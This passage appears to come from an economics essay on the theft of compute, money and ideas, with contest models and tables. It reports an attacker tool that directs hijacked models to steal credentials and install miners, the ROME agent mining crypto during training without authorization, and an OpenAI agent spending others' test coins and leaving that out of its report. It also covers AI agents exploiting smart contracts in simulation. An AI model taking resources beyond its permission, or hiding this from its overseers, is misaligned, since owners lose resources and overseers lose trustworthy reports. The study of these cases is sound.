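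| GPUs the company needs | Idle GPUs taken | Busy GPUs taken | Company's loss per hour | Loss per $1 of thief's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 0 | $6.00 | $0.30 |
| 85 | 15 | 5 | $19.50 | $0.98 |
| 95 | 5 | 15 | $46.50 | $2.33 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | $60.00 | $3.00 |

In the top row, the theft is economically almost the same as a harmless copy because, although GPU time is still rivalrous, nobody else wanted those hours. In the bottom row, the company loses three times what the thief gains. L is below half of g, the break-even point for the pair, only in the top row.

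Even a theft that leaves some chips idle can slow the owner down, because jobs arrive unevenly and sometimes have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average time from submitting a job to getting the result is:

running time / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the machine is busy. A modest theft of computing time can cause long delays on a machine that was already crowded. Suppose an intruder's jobs add ten percentage points to u. If the machine was busy half the time, the average time to finish a job rises from 2 to 2.5 times the running time. If it was busy 85% of the time, the average rises from 6.7 to 20 times the running time.

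Sysdig points out that an exposed local server attracts thieves because it has no quota and generates no invoice. An owner who runs a model on its own hardware might notice only that its own work has slowed down or that its power bill has gone up.

When a victim rents its AI access, the chips belong to the provider, which may bear some of the loss. Suppose a thief runs up a $1 million bill, and serving the calls costs the provider $300,000 in electricity and delays to other customers' work. If the victim pays, the other $700,000 is a transfer from the victim to the provider. If the provider cancels the bill, it loses $300,000 and the victim loses nothing on the calls. Either way, serving the calls uses up $300,000 of resources. That figure would be lower if the provider had plenty of idle chips, but the bill would be the same.

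Whether a company survives can depend on who pays for stolen computing time. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that a developer at a three-person Mexican firm says its Google AI account, which normally cost $180 a month, ran up $82,314 in 48 hours, enough to cover about 38 years of normal use. A Google representative's first reply suggested that the charge would stand, and the developer feared bankruptcy. This is the victim's own account, and the article appeared before the dispute was over. If the firm did go under, the loss could exceed the bill, because the owners would also lose any future earnings from the business.

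Usage limits reduce the bill but can make access rivalrous even when the provider has chips to spare. If an account allows 1,000 calls a minute and a thief makes all of them, the owner can make none. One resale operation in Google's study used up a victim's quotas in this way to serve its own customers. Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed the traffic.

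CrowdStrike also describes "cost harvesting", in which the attacker runs up the bill only to hurt the victim. Such an attacker has no use for the answers but cares about the size of the bill, even if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

### Mining programs that delete their rivals

Thieves can also get in each other's way, because two cryptocurrency miners on the same server have to share its processor and each earns less than it would alone. SonicWall's *Cryptojackers target servers running Alibaba Cloud* describes a miner that begins by disabling other miners and any program that might compete for the processor. One part of it looks specifically for software from TeamTNT and Kinsing, two of the leading cryptojacking groups. According to Palo Alto Networks, another miner, Pro-Ocean, tries to remove rival programs before it installs itself, then shuts down anything that uses the processor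 heavily to free the whole processor for itself.

Security researchers have also tracked longer feuds between the groups they call Pacha and Rocke, and between Kinsing and 8220. Each group's malware deletes its rival's, and control of a server can pass back and forth.

These contests are the closest observed case of software fighting software over a rivalrous resource. They are still fights between people, who wrote the programs and listed the rivals to delete. The programs don't assess whether a fight is worth having.

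The fights make economic sense even when a single server is worth very little, because the code that removes a rival can be reused cheaply. Suppose a hijacked server earns $1 a day from mining and two programs share it equally. Removing the rival is worth an extra 50 cents a day, too little to justify anyone's attention. But a group can write the code once and run it on every server it enters. On 10,000 such servers, the code would bring in an extra $5,000 a day.

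If both groups can delete each other's programs and both keep coming back, neither can hold a server for long. The fighting doesn't create more processor time, and the owner gains little when one thief replaces another. The owner may be worse off, because a program like Pro-Ocean can shut down the owner's work along with rival programs. That takes the owner from the top row of the table above to the bottom row and gives them a strong reason to investigate. A miner that used only idle capacity would earn less each day but might last longer.

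### An AI tool that runs on its victims' models

In 2026, Symantec found a tool that combines LLMjacking with mining. The company had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the tool's operators sent it their complete instructions, thinking a real model would carry them out. They instructed the model to search for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

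Symantec published its findings on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy did not execute the attackers' tools, so the instructions show what the operators wanted but not what the tool achieved. Symantec did not say how many attacks succeeded. It logged more than 127,000 requests to the decoy from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for exposed services, and they cannot all be the work of this tool.

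Under the plan, some victims pay for the model that directs the attack, and others supply the processor time for mining.

Symantec thought the operators had designed the tool to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Whether the tool could sustain itself depends on how many new models each hijacked model helps to capture, on average, before its owner shuts the thief out. Symantec could not measure that average with its decoy. If it is above one, the number of hijacked models tends to grow. If it is 0.9, ten hijacked models lead to about 100 in total, including the first ten, before the chain dies out.

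Stolen compute also changes the contest itself, because the raider no longer pays for all of its own effort. Suppose g and L are both 100, and the raider pays only a fraction c of the cost of its effort because somebody else's machine does the rest. Repeating the earlier calculation gives:

chance of success = g/(g + cL)

If c is one tenth, the raider's chance of success rises from 50% to 91%. The attack takes 83 units of effort, but the raider bears only 8 of them. The other 74 are a loss to the owner of the hijacked model, a third party with no stake in the fight. The defender cuts its guarding from 25 units to 8, and total effort rises from 50 to 91. The real value of c is unknown. Human operators still have to build and maintain the tool, but a model directing up to 100,000 steps would do much of the work.

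### The ROME incident

The operators of the Symantec tool told it to install miners. In an earlier incident, an AI agent run by a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, apparently began mining without being told to. In *Let It Flow* (2025), Weixun Wang and colleagues describe how they built ROME, a model that writes code and carries out tasks on computers. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

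Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration mistake, but the alerts came back at irregular intervals over several runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and that the agent had started the actions that led to it.

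The agent had diverted GPU capacity from training to mining and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. The team says that this raised its costs, but doesn't give the GPU-hours, money or time involved, or say where any coins went. *Let It Flow* also describes GPUs standing partly idle during training while the slowest tasks finish. If the mining used those periods, it would have cost less than the same hours at a busy time, but the team doesn't link the mining to them.

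Wang and colleagues concluded that the mining was neither requested in the task prompts nor required for the tasks. They called the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase recalls Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but it could mean either that the agent sought money as a step towards its goal or only that the mining was a by-product of how it learned to use tools.

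Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised doubts under the post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*. One noticed that the account appears in *Let It Flow* where the paper describes preparing training data, before it describes training ROME. Other models produced much of that data, so one of them might have done the mining. However, the account refers to reinforcement learning, which suggests that ROME did it. Other commenters discussed whether an employee or an outside hacker could have been responsible.

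Another commenter quoted a post on X, attributed to Alibaba, that said the team had asked a model to investigate unusual processor use on a server. According to the post, the model simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it. By contrast, *Let It Flow* reports that the agent acted outside its intended sandbox and diverted real GPU capacity. The post is unverified, and the two accounts may not concern the same event. Neither the research team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions from Axios for its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

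If the published account is right, ROME took a rivalrous resource without being told to. This matters for security, because owners have to guard against such behavior whatever its cause. It is much weaker evidence for the general drive to acquire resources that Omohundro described, because there is no sign that ROME spent any coins or that they would have helped it with its tasks. The mining happened more than once, but only in one team's training system, so the episodes may share a cause.

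A more useful test is whether agents take more when taking is rewarded. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports such a training experiment. In one task, an agent could complete more work by using resources it had no permission to use. Training that rewarded completed work made the agent more productive with or without permission. But when it lacked permission, profitable violations also rose sharply, in tests of 48 attempts per condition. On some other tasks, training produced such violations where the untrained model had shown none.

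This supports the claim that rewarding output can teach an agent to take resources when taking them produces more output, which is narrower than the claim that agents have a universal drive to take them. The experimenters set up the task so that violations led to more reward, so their result doesn't explain why ROME would mine coins that earned it no known reward. It does suggest that a company could unintentionally train an agent to take compute by rewarding results and ignoring what the agent used to get them.

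### Crowding without theft

Agents can waste a shared resource even when all of them are entitled to it. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested this with seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents could not see the limit. Each ran a small language model that predicted the next round's demand from recent rounds, and outside code turned the prediction into a probability of trying to use the resource.

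If no more agents tried than there was room for, those that tried gained a point and those that held back lost one. If too many tried, the scoring was reversed. The experiment ran for 500 rounds from each of 20 random starting points. Johnson compared populations with different models, with and without simple learning, and with and without a rule that let agents form groups.

Diverse, learning populations overloaded the resource more often than agents that tossed weighted coins when there was room for fewer than about half the agents. The learning populations did better, and almost never overloaded it, when there was room for more than about half. Forming groups reduced overload when the resource was very scarce, because it limited how many agents moved together, but made things slightly worse when there was plenty. In one of Johnson's illustrations, seven electric cars with two charging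 points would do best with identical, simple software, but with five charging points, more varied software that learns would be worth having.

Coin-tossing does not solve the problem either. If seven agents each try with probability 2/7 for a resource with room for two, more than two will try in about 32% of rounds. The comparison also somewhat favors the coin-tossers, because Johnson set their probability to the correct ratio of room to agents, while the other agents had to respond to past demand.

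When the resource had room for only one agent, some agents in the grouped population won 84% of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in about 92% of rounds. Agents win an overloaded round by staying away, so most of those wins came from holding back rather than from using the resource.

The models in the experiment were old and tiny, with at most 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Code outside the models supplied the learning and the groups. Johnson argues that devices such as cars would run small models, and cites a companion study in which larger commercial models did worse at the same kind of game. Neither result shows how current agents would behave on a real GPU cluster, where they could queue, see the load or ask one another to wait.

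The experiment separates crowding from theft. When too many agents try at once in Johnson's game, they all lose a point, even though none has attacked another or taken anything it had no right to use. In a contest over a GPU-hour, the winner at least gets the hour.

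## Money and the secrets that control it

The price of a stolen GPU-hour can be a long way from what either side gains or loses. Money is simpler. If a thief moves $100 out of someone's account, the thief has $100 more and the owner has $100 less, so at the moment of transfer g and L are equal. That makes money the closest match to the prize in the standard models, at least in dollars. (The same $1,000 might mean little to the thief and a month's rent to the owner.)

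An AI agent has no direct use for money, but it can exchange money for chips, electricity, data, software and people's work. The Symantec researchers pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine that running a model always costs someone money, whether in processor time or in fees. An agent can also save money for later, which it can't do with GPU-hours. A stolen dataset is harder to exchange than money because it is valuable only to a buyer who wants that data and doesn't already have it.

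### Secrets that open something

A program gets money by sending information that a bank or a payment network will act on, such as a password, a key or a convincing payment instruction.

Some information, such as a chemical formula or a customer list, is valuable for its content, and anyone who has a copy can use it without the owner's cooperation. A password may be just a random string of characters, valuable only because it gives access to something else. Changing the password makes the old one worthless but leaves a copied customer list as useful as before, which is one way to tell the two kinds of information apart.

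Ten copies of a dataset may be worth up to ten times as much as one, but ten copies of the password to an account holding $1,000 are worth at most $1,000 in total.

### The race for a copied key

A cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a shared public record of how many coins each address holds. Each ordinary address has a private key, a secret number that authorizes payments from it. The network accepts any valid payment signed with the key and doesn't check who signed.

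Suppose an address holds $10,000 in bitcoin and a thief copies its key. Nothing on the blockchain changes, and the owner, who still has the key and the coins, may not know that anyone else has the key. But the thief can now spend the coins just as the owner can. Whoever first sends them to an address with a different key gets the whole balance. If the thief does so first, the owner still has the original key, but the address it controls is empty.

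Once a thief has copied the key, the owner can't cancel it and can only try to move the coins before the thief does. Attack and defence are then the same action, so Grossman and Kim's separation of the two no longer applies, although it still applies to the earlier fight over the key.

The race also gives a reason to use the ratio form of the contest success function. Suppose each side is equally likely to act at any moment until one of them does, the thief at an average rate of *a* times an hour and the owner at *d*. The chance that the thief acts first is:

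a / (a + d)

Effort makes each side faster. If the thief would take an hour on average and the owner three, the thief wins three times in four, the same odds that a side with 30 guns has against a side with 10.

Each extra thief lowers the others' chances of getting the money, as would happen with a GPU-hour. If four thieves have the key and each would need an hour on average to take the money, each has a 23% chance of getting it first and the owner has about an 8% chance.

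A thief who expects no competition may wait. If $100 a day flows into the address holding $10,000, waiting a day raises the amount to steal by 1%, which is worthwhile only if the chance of another thief taking the money that day is below about 1%. A thief who suspects that others have the key will probably take the money at once.

### Changing the lock

Owners of passwords and access tokens (strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords) are usually better off. The service checks the secret each time it is used, so it can stop accepting it, which makes every copy useless at once. The owner's loss is then limited to what the thief did before the change.

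Credentials can spread without anyone losing them. OpenAI disclosed that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Revoking the token would have shut out both agents and anyone else who had found it.

Thieves also deliberately seek credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking credentials for Amazon's cloud service, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. A cloud credential can give access to both computing time and files.

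Revocation doesn't undo what the thief has already done. The security company Straiker says criminals used AI agents to target more than 400 financial organizations, collect passwords and get into bank accounts with little human involvement. According to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, Anthropic revoked the credential the attackers were using to reach its Claude models. That cut off one of their tools, but it didn't make customers' stolen passwords secret again. Nobody has independently verified Straiker's findings across all the targets, and the figure of 400 counts targets, not confirmed break-ins.

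A thief may not need the victim's password. CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorized payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Changing a password does little good if an employee or a program with proper access has sent the money. But a bank balance is an entry in the bank's own records, so the bank can freeze the receiving account and sometimes reverse the transfer.

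### Freezing the money

Some cryptocurrencies have a similar safeguard. Companies such as Tether and Circle issue tokens worth a dollar each and can block any address that holds them. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer that could do this.

The theft of about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 shows the difference. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, although President Trump said it was not yet clear that North Korea was responsible. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), most of the theft took about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, but the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether. Tether said it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers'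 *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. The figures conflict, but both accounts describe freezes made in well under an hour.

Freezing stolen money reduces the taker's gain, but the owner's loss stays the same until somebody returns the money. Two weeks after the Binance theft, companies and the US government had frozen more than $2.7 billion, and the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it. Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) explains that a judge would typically then decide who has a legitimate claim. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion of its tokens over the years and that about 1.2 billion, or roughly one in six, have gone back to their owners and law enforcement. The frozen total includes the recent Binance funds and some money frozen under sanctions.

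The earlier formulas show how freezing affects the contest. Suppose a raid would take 100 and both sides expect an issuer to freeze 40% of it, close to the share frozen in the Binance case.

| What happens to the 40% | g | L | Chance of success | Raider's payoff | Owner's payoff | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not frozen | 100 | 100 | 50% | +25 | −75 | −50 |
| Frozen and kept | 60 | 100 | 38% | +8 | −61 | −53 |
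| Frozen and returned | 60 | 60 | 50% | +15 | −45 | −30 |

Freezing alone makes the raid much less attractive and helps the owner, because fewer raids succeed. Together, the owner and raider do slightly worse than with no freezing, since neither can spend the frozen money. The money isn't lost to everyone, because the issuer still holds whatever backs the tokens. Returning the money is best for the owner. It is also better for the raider than leaving the money frozen, because an owner who expects to get some of it back spends less on guarding it.

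Tracing works in a similar way. The blockchain is public, so investigators can follow stolen coins and ask exchanges to refuse them. After the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the thieves had quickly converted some of the money and spread it over thousands of addresses. Having to hide the money reduces what the thieves gain but returns nothing to Bybit.

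Someone else can also take over the loss without reducing it. According to Yeni Şafak's *FBI*, Binance promised to cover the whole theft and set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own money, which protects its customers by moving the loss to the company. The price of bitcoin also fell by nearly 5% and ether by 6%, so people with no connection to Binance lost money on paper, as did the thieves on the coins they still held.

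### Flaws that anyone can find

Some blockchain money is held in smart contracts, which are programs that pay out funds under fixed rules without anyone approving each payment. A flaw in such a program can let whoever finds it move the money, as a private key would. The code is often public, so a thief may be able to find the flaw without stealing any secret, and others can find it too.

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, measured how much money AI agents could take in this way. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they gave an agent up to an hour to find a flaw and profit from it on a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment, so all the takings were simulated.

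With eight tries at each of the 405 contracts, ten models together exploited 207 and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of those attacks could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers separately examined contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three models together exploited 19 of these, about 56%, and took up to $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts. Across the recent attacks, the amount taken depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had almost nothing to do with how complicated the code was.

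The researchers describe the $4.6 million as a lower bound on the economic harm such agents could do. But the simulation included no rivals, and real thieves had already found every one of these flaws, so an agent would have had to beat them to the money.

A second experiment comes closer to the economics of a real theft. The researchers ran agents against 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings. Running the cheaper model, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218.

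While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in one of the two contracts, an anonymous volunteer rescued it first and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract, and a real attacker drained about $1,000 from it four days after the agents' discovery. The rescued contract accounted for about $2,500 of the simulated takings, so a thief who had paid for the whole search but failed to reach that contract first would have lost money.

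Cheaper agents won't necessarily make each thief richer, because they also attract more searchers. If searching cost a tenth as much, the $3,694 would support ten equally fast searchers instead of one, and together they would spend nearly all of it on the search. An owner has to check only one contract, and the average run in the experiment cost $1.22. One run can miss a flaw, but a hundred would cost only about $122, which is little for anyone with serious money at stake.

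Finding the flaw helps the owner only if the owner can still change the contract. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real incidents to test both attack and repair. It checks each repair by replaying the old attack and legitimate transactions, because the repaired contract must block the attack and still work for legitimate users. It can test repairs only on contracts designed to allow upgrades.

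Later models have done much better in simulation. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 attacks reported after the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. They calculate that the amount taken has doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5. That rate can't last long, because it would turn $35 million into about $5 trillion within a year, and the contracts hold a limited amount of money. With only 12 contracts, one that holds a lot of money can also change the trend considerably.

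### Worthless coins that were still worth taking

An OpenAI agent has taken cryptocurrency without permission outside a simulator, although the coins had no market value. On 26 June 2026, during training, a GPT-5.6 Sol model was working on a trading program that it had to put on Sepolia, a public network for testing Ethereum software. Doing so required a small fee in test coins. OpenAI had not given the model a funded account or permission to spend from accounts it found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

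The model used publicly known recovery phrases, lists of words that regenerate private keys, to look for accounts. It found one with enough coins and spent some of them. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model briefly considered whether this was ethical, then decided that the coins were "effectively abandoned" and worthless. The model didn't say in its final report where the money came from, and OpenAI didn't discover the incident until 25 September.

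Anyone could have taken the coins first, because the keys were public. The case is also better evidence than the ROME mining that an agent will take money as a means to something else, since the coins paid for a step in its task. Their price was zero, but the agent still had a reason to take them because it needed them to finish the task. The owner could also still have lost something. The model had failed to get test coins from the services that give them away, and another developer who was counting on that account could have had the same trouble.

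## When the thing taken is an idea

Somebody has to make a file before anyone can fight over it. But people who could create something new may find that copying pays better, and if enough of them copy, there will be little left to copy. Grossman modeled this choice in *Inventors and Pirates* (circulated in 2000, published in 2005), using a production-appropriation model in which the prize is the money that ideas can earn.

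### Inventors and pirates

In the basic version, everyone is equally talented and becomes either an inventor or a pirate, whichever pays better. Inventors divide their time between creating ideas and guarding them. Guarding includes encrypting work, locking doors, filing patents, hiring lawyers, and working on less valuable ideas because they are harder to copy. Piracy also includes legal imitation, such as knock-offs of a designer's dress.

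Let x be the number of pirates per inventor, and y the hours an inventor spends guarding for every hour spent creating. An inventor who did nothing but create would produce ideas that sell for Ω. Guarding cuts this to Ω/(1 + y). The inventor keeps a share s of that amount and pirates get the rest:

s = y/(y + θx)

This is the ratio form of the contest success function again, with guarding set against the number of pirates. The constant θ measures how easy piracy is. In Grossman's examples, the compression technology that made music easy to copy raised θ, while better encryption or more efficient patent courts would lower it.

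An inventor's income is therefore:

Ωy/[(1 + y)(y + θx)]

An inventor who spends more time guarding keeps a larger share of what they create but creates less. Income is highest when these two effects balance, at y = √(θx). If the number of pirates per inventor quadruples, inventors only double their guarding per hour of creation.

Pirates divide their takings equally, so each gets (1 − s)/x of what one inventor produces. People switch between the two occupations until both pay the same, which happens when s = (1 − s)/x. Combining this with the formula for s gives y = θ, and the guarding rule then gives x = θ as well. It follows that:

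share an inventor keeps = 1/(1 + θ)

value of ideas created per person = Ω/(1 + θ)²

The square appears because piracy reduces creation in two ways. A fraction θ/(1 + θ) of the people don't invent, and those who do invent spend the same fraction of their time guarding.

Ninety people who could each create ideas worth $100,000 a year could create $9 million in total. If θ is 0.5, a third of them become pirates and the other 60 spend a third of their time guarding. They create ideas worth $4 million, about 44% of the potential, and inventors and pirates each earn about $44,000. Of the missing $5 million, $3 million is what the pirates would have created and $2 million is what the inventors would have created in the time they spent guarding. The $1.3 million that pirates take from inventors is not part of that loss, because the pirates have it.

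If θ is 1, half the people are pirates, inventors spend half their time guarding and keep half of what their ideas earn, and the group creates a quarter of what it could.

Piracy never disappears completely in this version. If nearly everyone invented, inventors would do little to guard their ideas, and the first few pirates would earn more than the inventors.

### Whether inventors guard too much

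Grossman concludes that inventors probably guard their ideas too much. More guarding lets an inventor keep money that would otherwise go to a pirate, but it doesn't increase the idea's total earnings, and it takes time the inventor could have spent creating.

He derives this result from a version of the model with a few geniuses. Suppose there are eight ordinary people for every genius, a genius could create ideas worth 100 and an ordinary person ideas worth 1, and θ is 0.5. All the geniuses then become inventors and everyone else becomes a pirate. With eight pirates per inventor, each genius spends two hours guarding for every hour creating, and produces ideas worth 33.

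If all the geniuses cut their guarding to just over half an hour per hour of creation, each would produce ideas worth almost 67. The same people would still be pirates, and geniuses would still earn slightly more by inventing than by turning to piracy. But each genius's income would fall from about 11 to about 7, so none has a reason to make the cut. To be sure of deterring every pirate, the geniuses and anyone who joined them in inventing would have to guard for over 50 hours per hour of creation, and each group of nine people would then produce ideas worth only about 2.

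When everyone is equally talented, the same equations lead to the opposite conclusion. If all inventors spent slightly more than θ hours guarding their ideas per hour of creation, piracy would yield less than inventing no matter how few pirates there were, so everyone would invent. In the example of 90 people, the value of ideas created would rise from 44% of the potential to almost 67%. But inventors would not keep guarding voluntarily, because each would do better to stop once there were no pirates.

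The answer therefore depends on what the pirates would create if they gave up piracy. Agents running copies of the same model have about the same ability, as in the version with equal talent. A leading AI company surrounded by much weaker imitators is more like the genius.

### A fixed pie made of ideas

Grossman assumes that an idea earns the same total however many pirates share it. The inventor therefore loses a dollar for every dollar a pirate makes, so the loss share λ is 1. Although the idea is nonrival, Grossman models it like the pot of butter in the older models.

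The assumption holds only if a lower price attracts just enough extra buyers to keep revenue the same. For example, a program might sell 1,000 copies at $100 or 2,000 copies at $50. Sellers take in $100,000 either way, but at the lower price the original 1,000 buyers save $50 each, and another 1,000 people have a program they would not have bought at $100.

Grossman acknowledges in a footnote that piracy can lower prices and so increase both the use of ideas and their value to society. He doesn't try to measure that value. His formula Ω/(1 + θ)² gives the saleable value of the ideas, which is what inventors and pirates earn from them. The social value also includes whatever users gain beyond the price they pay.

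The assumption is easy to relax. Let e be the amount pirates earn for every dollar they cost the inventor. It is 1 in Grossman's model. If pirates find new customers who would never have paid the inventor, e is above 1. If pirates undercut one another until the price collapses, e is below 1. The two occupations now pay the same when s = e(1 − s)/x, and solving as before gives:

y = θe

x = θe²

s = 1/(1 + θe)

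The table shows results for θ = 0.5, with the ideas created valued at what they would earn without piracy. The last two columns are percentages of Ω per person.

| Pirates' earnings per $1 of inventors' loss (e) | People who become pirates | Inventors' time spent guarding | Share inventors keep | Ideas created | Earnings of inventors and pirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 20% | 80% | 71% | 64% |
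| 1 | 33% | 33% | 67% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 17% | 25% |

Piracy is more profitable when pirates also find new customers, so more people give up inventing to become pirates. They keep switching until the extra profit is gone, and everyone ends up earning less than if the pirates had only taken the inventors' customers. Users get cheaper copies but have fewer than half as many ideas to choose from.

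This differs from the earlier model of two agents, in which a lower λ made both better off. Each agent there always produced something, while people in Grossman's model can stop producing and live entirely by copying. Grossman's result would be weaker if one person with a computer could do all the copying, since few people would have to stop inventing to serve the new customers.

In the table, a collapse in price seems to help creation, because few people would make a living from copies that sell for almost nothing. But the inventor would probably also lose more sales to each pirate, which means a higher θ. If θ rose to 2 while e fell to 0.5, the ideas created would be only 33% of the potential, compared with 44% in Grossman's version. A low price also wouldn't discourage a raider who wants to use the idea rather than sell it.

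### Free copies and the next program

Suppose 2,000 people want a program, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $200. A seller who controls the copies earns the most by charging $100, which brings in $100,000 from 1,000 buyers. Those buyers value the program at $150 on average, so its total benefit is $150,000. If copies were free, all 2,000 people would have it and the total benefit would be $200,000, but the seller would earn nothing.

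Once the program exists, free copying adds $50,000 to its value to society. But if it cost $60,000 to write and anyone writing it needed to earn that back, nobody would have written it knowing that copies would be free, and society would have missed out on a net benefit of $90,000.

Each program like this one yields a net benefit of $90,000 when its seller controls the copies and $140,000 when copies are free. Free copying is therefore better overall only if people would still write at least 64% of such programs.

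Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *Perfectly competitive innovation*, think economists have underestimated how much people would create without such control. They argue that profits in a competitive market "can and do sustain innovation", although they add that little is known about the source or size of these profits. In the 2002 version, they used this argument to challenge the view that patent and copyright monopolies are good for society. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Was Napster Right*, the paper attracted wide attention and "serious flak".

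A creator can profit from an idea even if anyone may copy it, because limited capacity makes copies scarce at first. A creator might supply only ten copies of a new design in the first month, to firms that would each earn $5,000 from having it early. The creator can charge those firms $50,000 in total, even if everyone can copy the design for free from the second month on. That would cover a creation cost of $40,000 but not $60,000.

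This works less well for files that anyone can copy in seconds, because they may not stay scarce long enough to earn much money. Even if a chip shortage limits how many copies of an AI model can run, much of the profit may go to the owners of the chips, who aren't necessarily the model's creators.

There is also a theoretical objection. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) had hoped to model companies that buy and resell data as perfectly competitive, meaning that each takes the market price as given. But a company that could buy data at one price and resell it at another would want to buy a single copy and sell it an infinite number of times. Limited copying capacity might answer this objection, but again only while copying takes time or money.

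*Growth and Intellectual Property* (Boldrin and Levine, 2006) argues for weaker protection even without competitive profits, using a more conventional model in which creators earn nothing once their protection ends. If an idea would bring in $2 for every $1 it cost under a permanent monopoly, its creator will still develop it with half that protection. If the market doubles in size and costs stay the same, a quarter is enough. Weaker protection means giving up some barely profitable ideas in exchange for cheaper access to all the others. Using data that include sales of novels and the value of German patents, the paper concludes that protection should shrink as markets grow, and that the law has been moving in the wrong direction.

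### Data that firms would produce anyway

Jones and Tonetti studied data, a nonrival good that nobody has to set out to create. In their model, each unit of a product that customers use generates one unit of data, as when a car records a drive. The firm that sells the product can use the data to improve it, and other firms could use the same data to improve theirs.

Software that looks for skin cancer, for example, learns from images of past patients. If each hospital trains software only on images of its own patients, every version will be worse than one trained on images from the whole country. But a hospital that sells its images may be helping a competitor.

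Firms in the model hoard data because they fear losing their place to a competitor. A firm that sold all its data would face a 20% chance of this each year, and selling less would reduce the risk. Losing the business is a disaster for the owner. But Jones and Tonetti point out in *Consumers should own their data* that the knowledge needed to make the product survives, because a new firm takes over. The owner's loss is therefore much larger than society's.

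The paper compares the best possible arrangement with three others, counting lost privacy as a harm to consumers. The table gives welfare under each alternative as a percentage of the best case, measured by how far best-case consumption would have to fall to leave people equally badly off.

| Arrangement | Share of data that other firms use | Chance per year that a firm is replaced | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
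| Best possible | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data and can sell it | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data and can sell it | 13% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| The law bans sales of data | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Hoarding reduces consumption by about 7% in this example, and a ban on sales reduces it by 60%. Under a ban, each firm can learn only from its own customers, however many other firms there are. Consumers share more data than firms do because they have no reason to fear that a competitor will displace a firm, but they still hold some back to protect their privacy.

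Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration, not an estimate for the American economy. They chose the 20% risk themselves, and their model assumes that every firm's data is equally useful to all the others. This could be roughly true of companies that make self-driving cars, but a carmaker would gain little from a hospital's skin images. The CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous* argues that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry.

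The model also makes sharing look safer than it would be if firms had to work to produce their data. A driver who buys a car to get to work generates data whether or not the carmaker can keep it secret, but a company that pays people to drive test cars might stop if it had to give the results to its competitors. In slides for a 2020 talk, Jones and Tonetti mention this second way of producing data as an alternative to the one they modelled, and list a weaker incentive to collect or create data among the costs of forced sharing.

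### Discoveries that agents make for themselves

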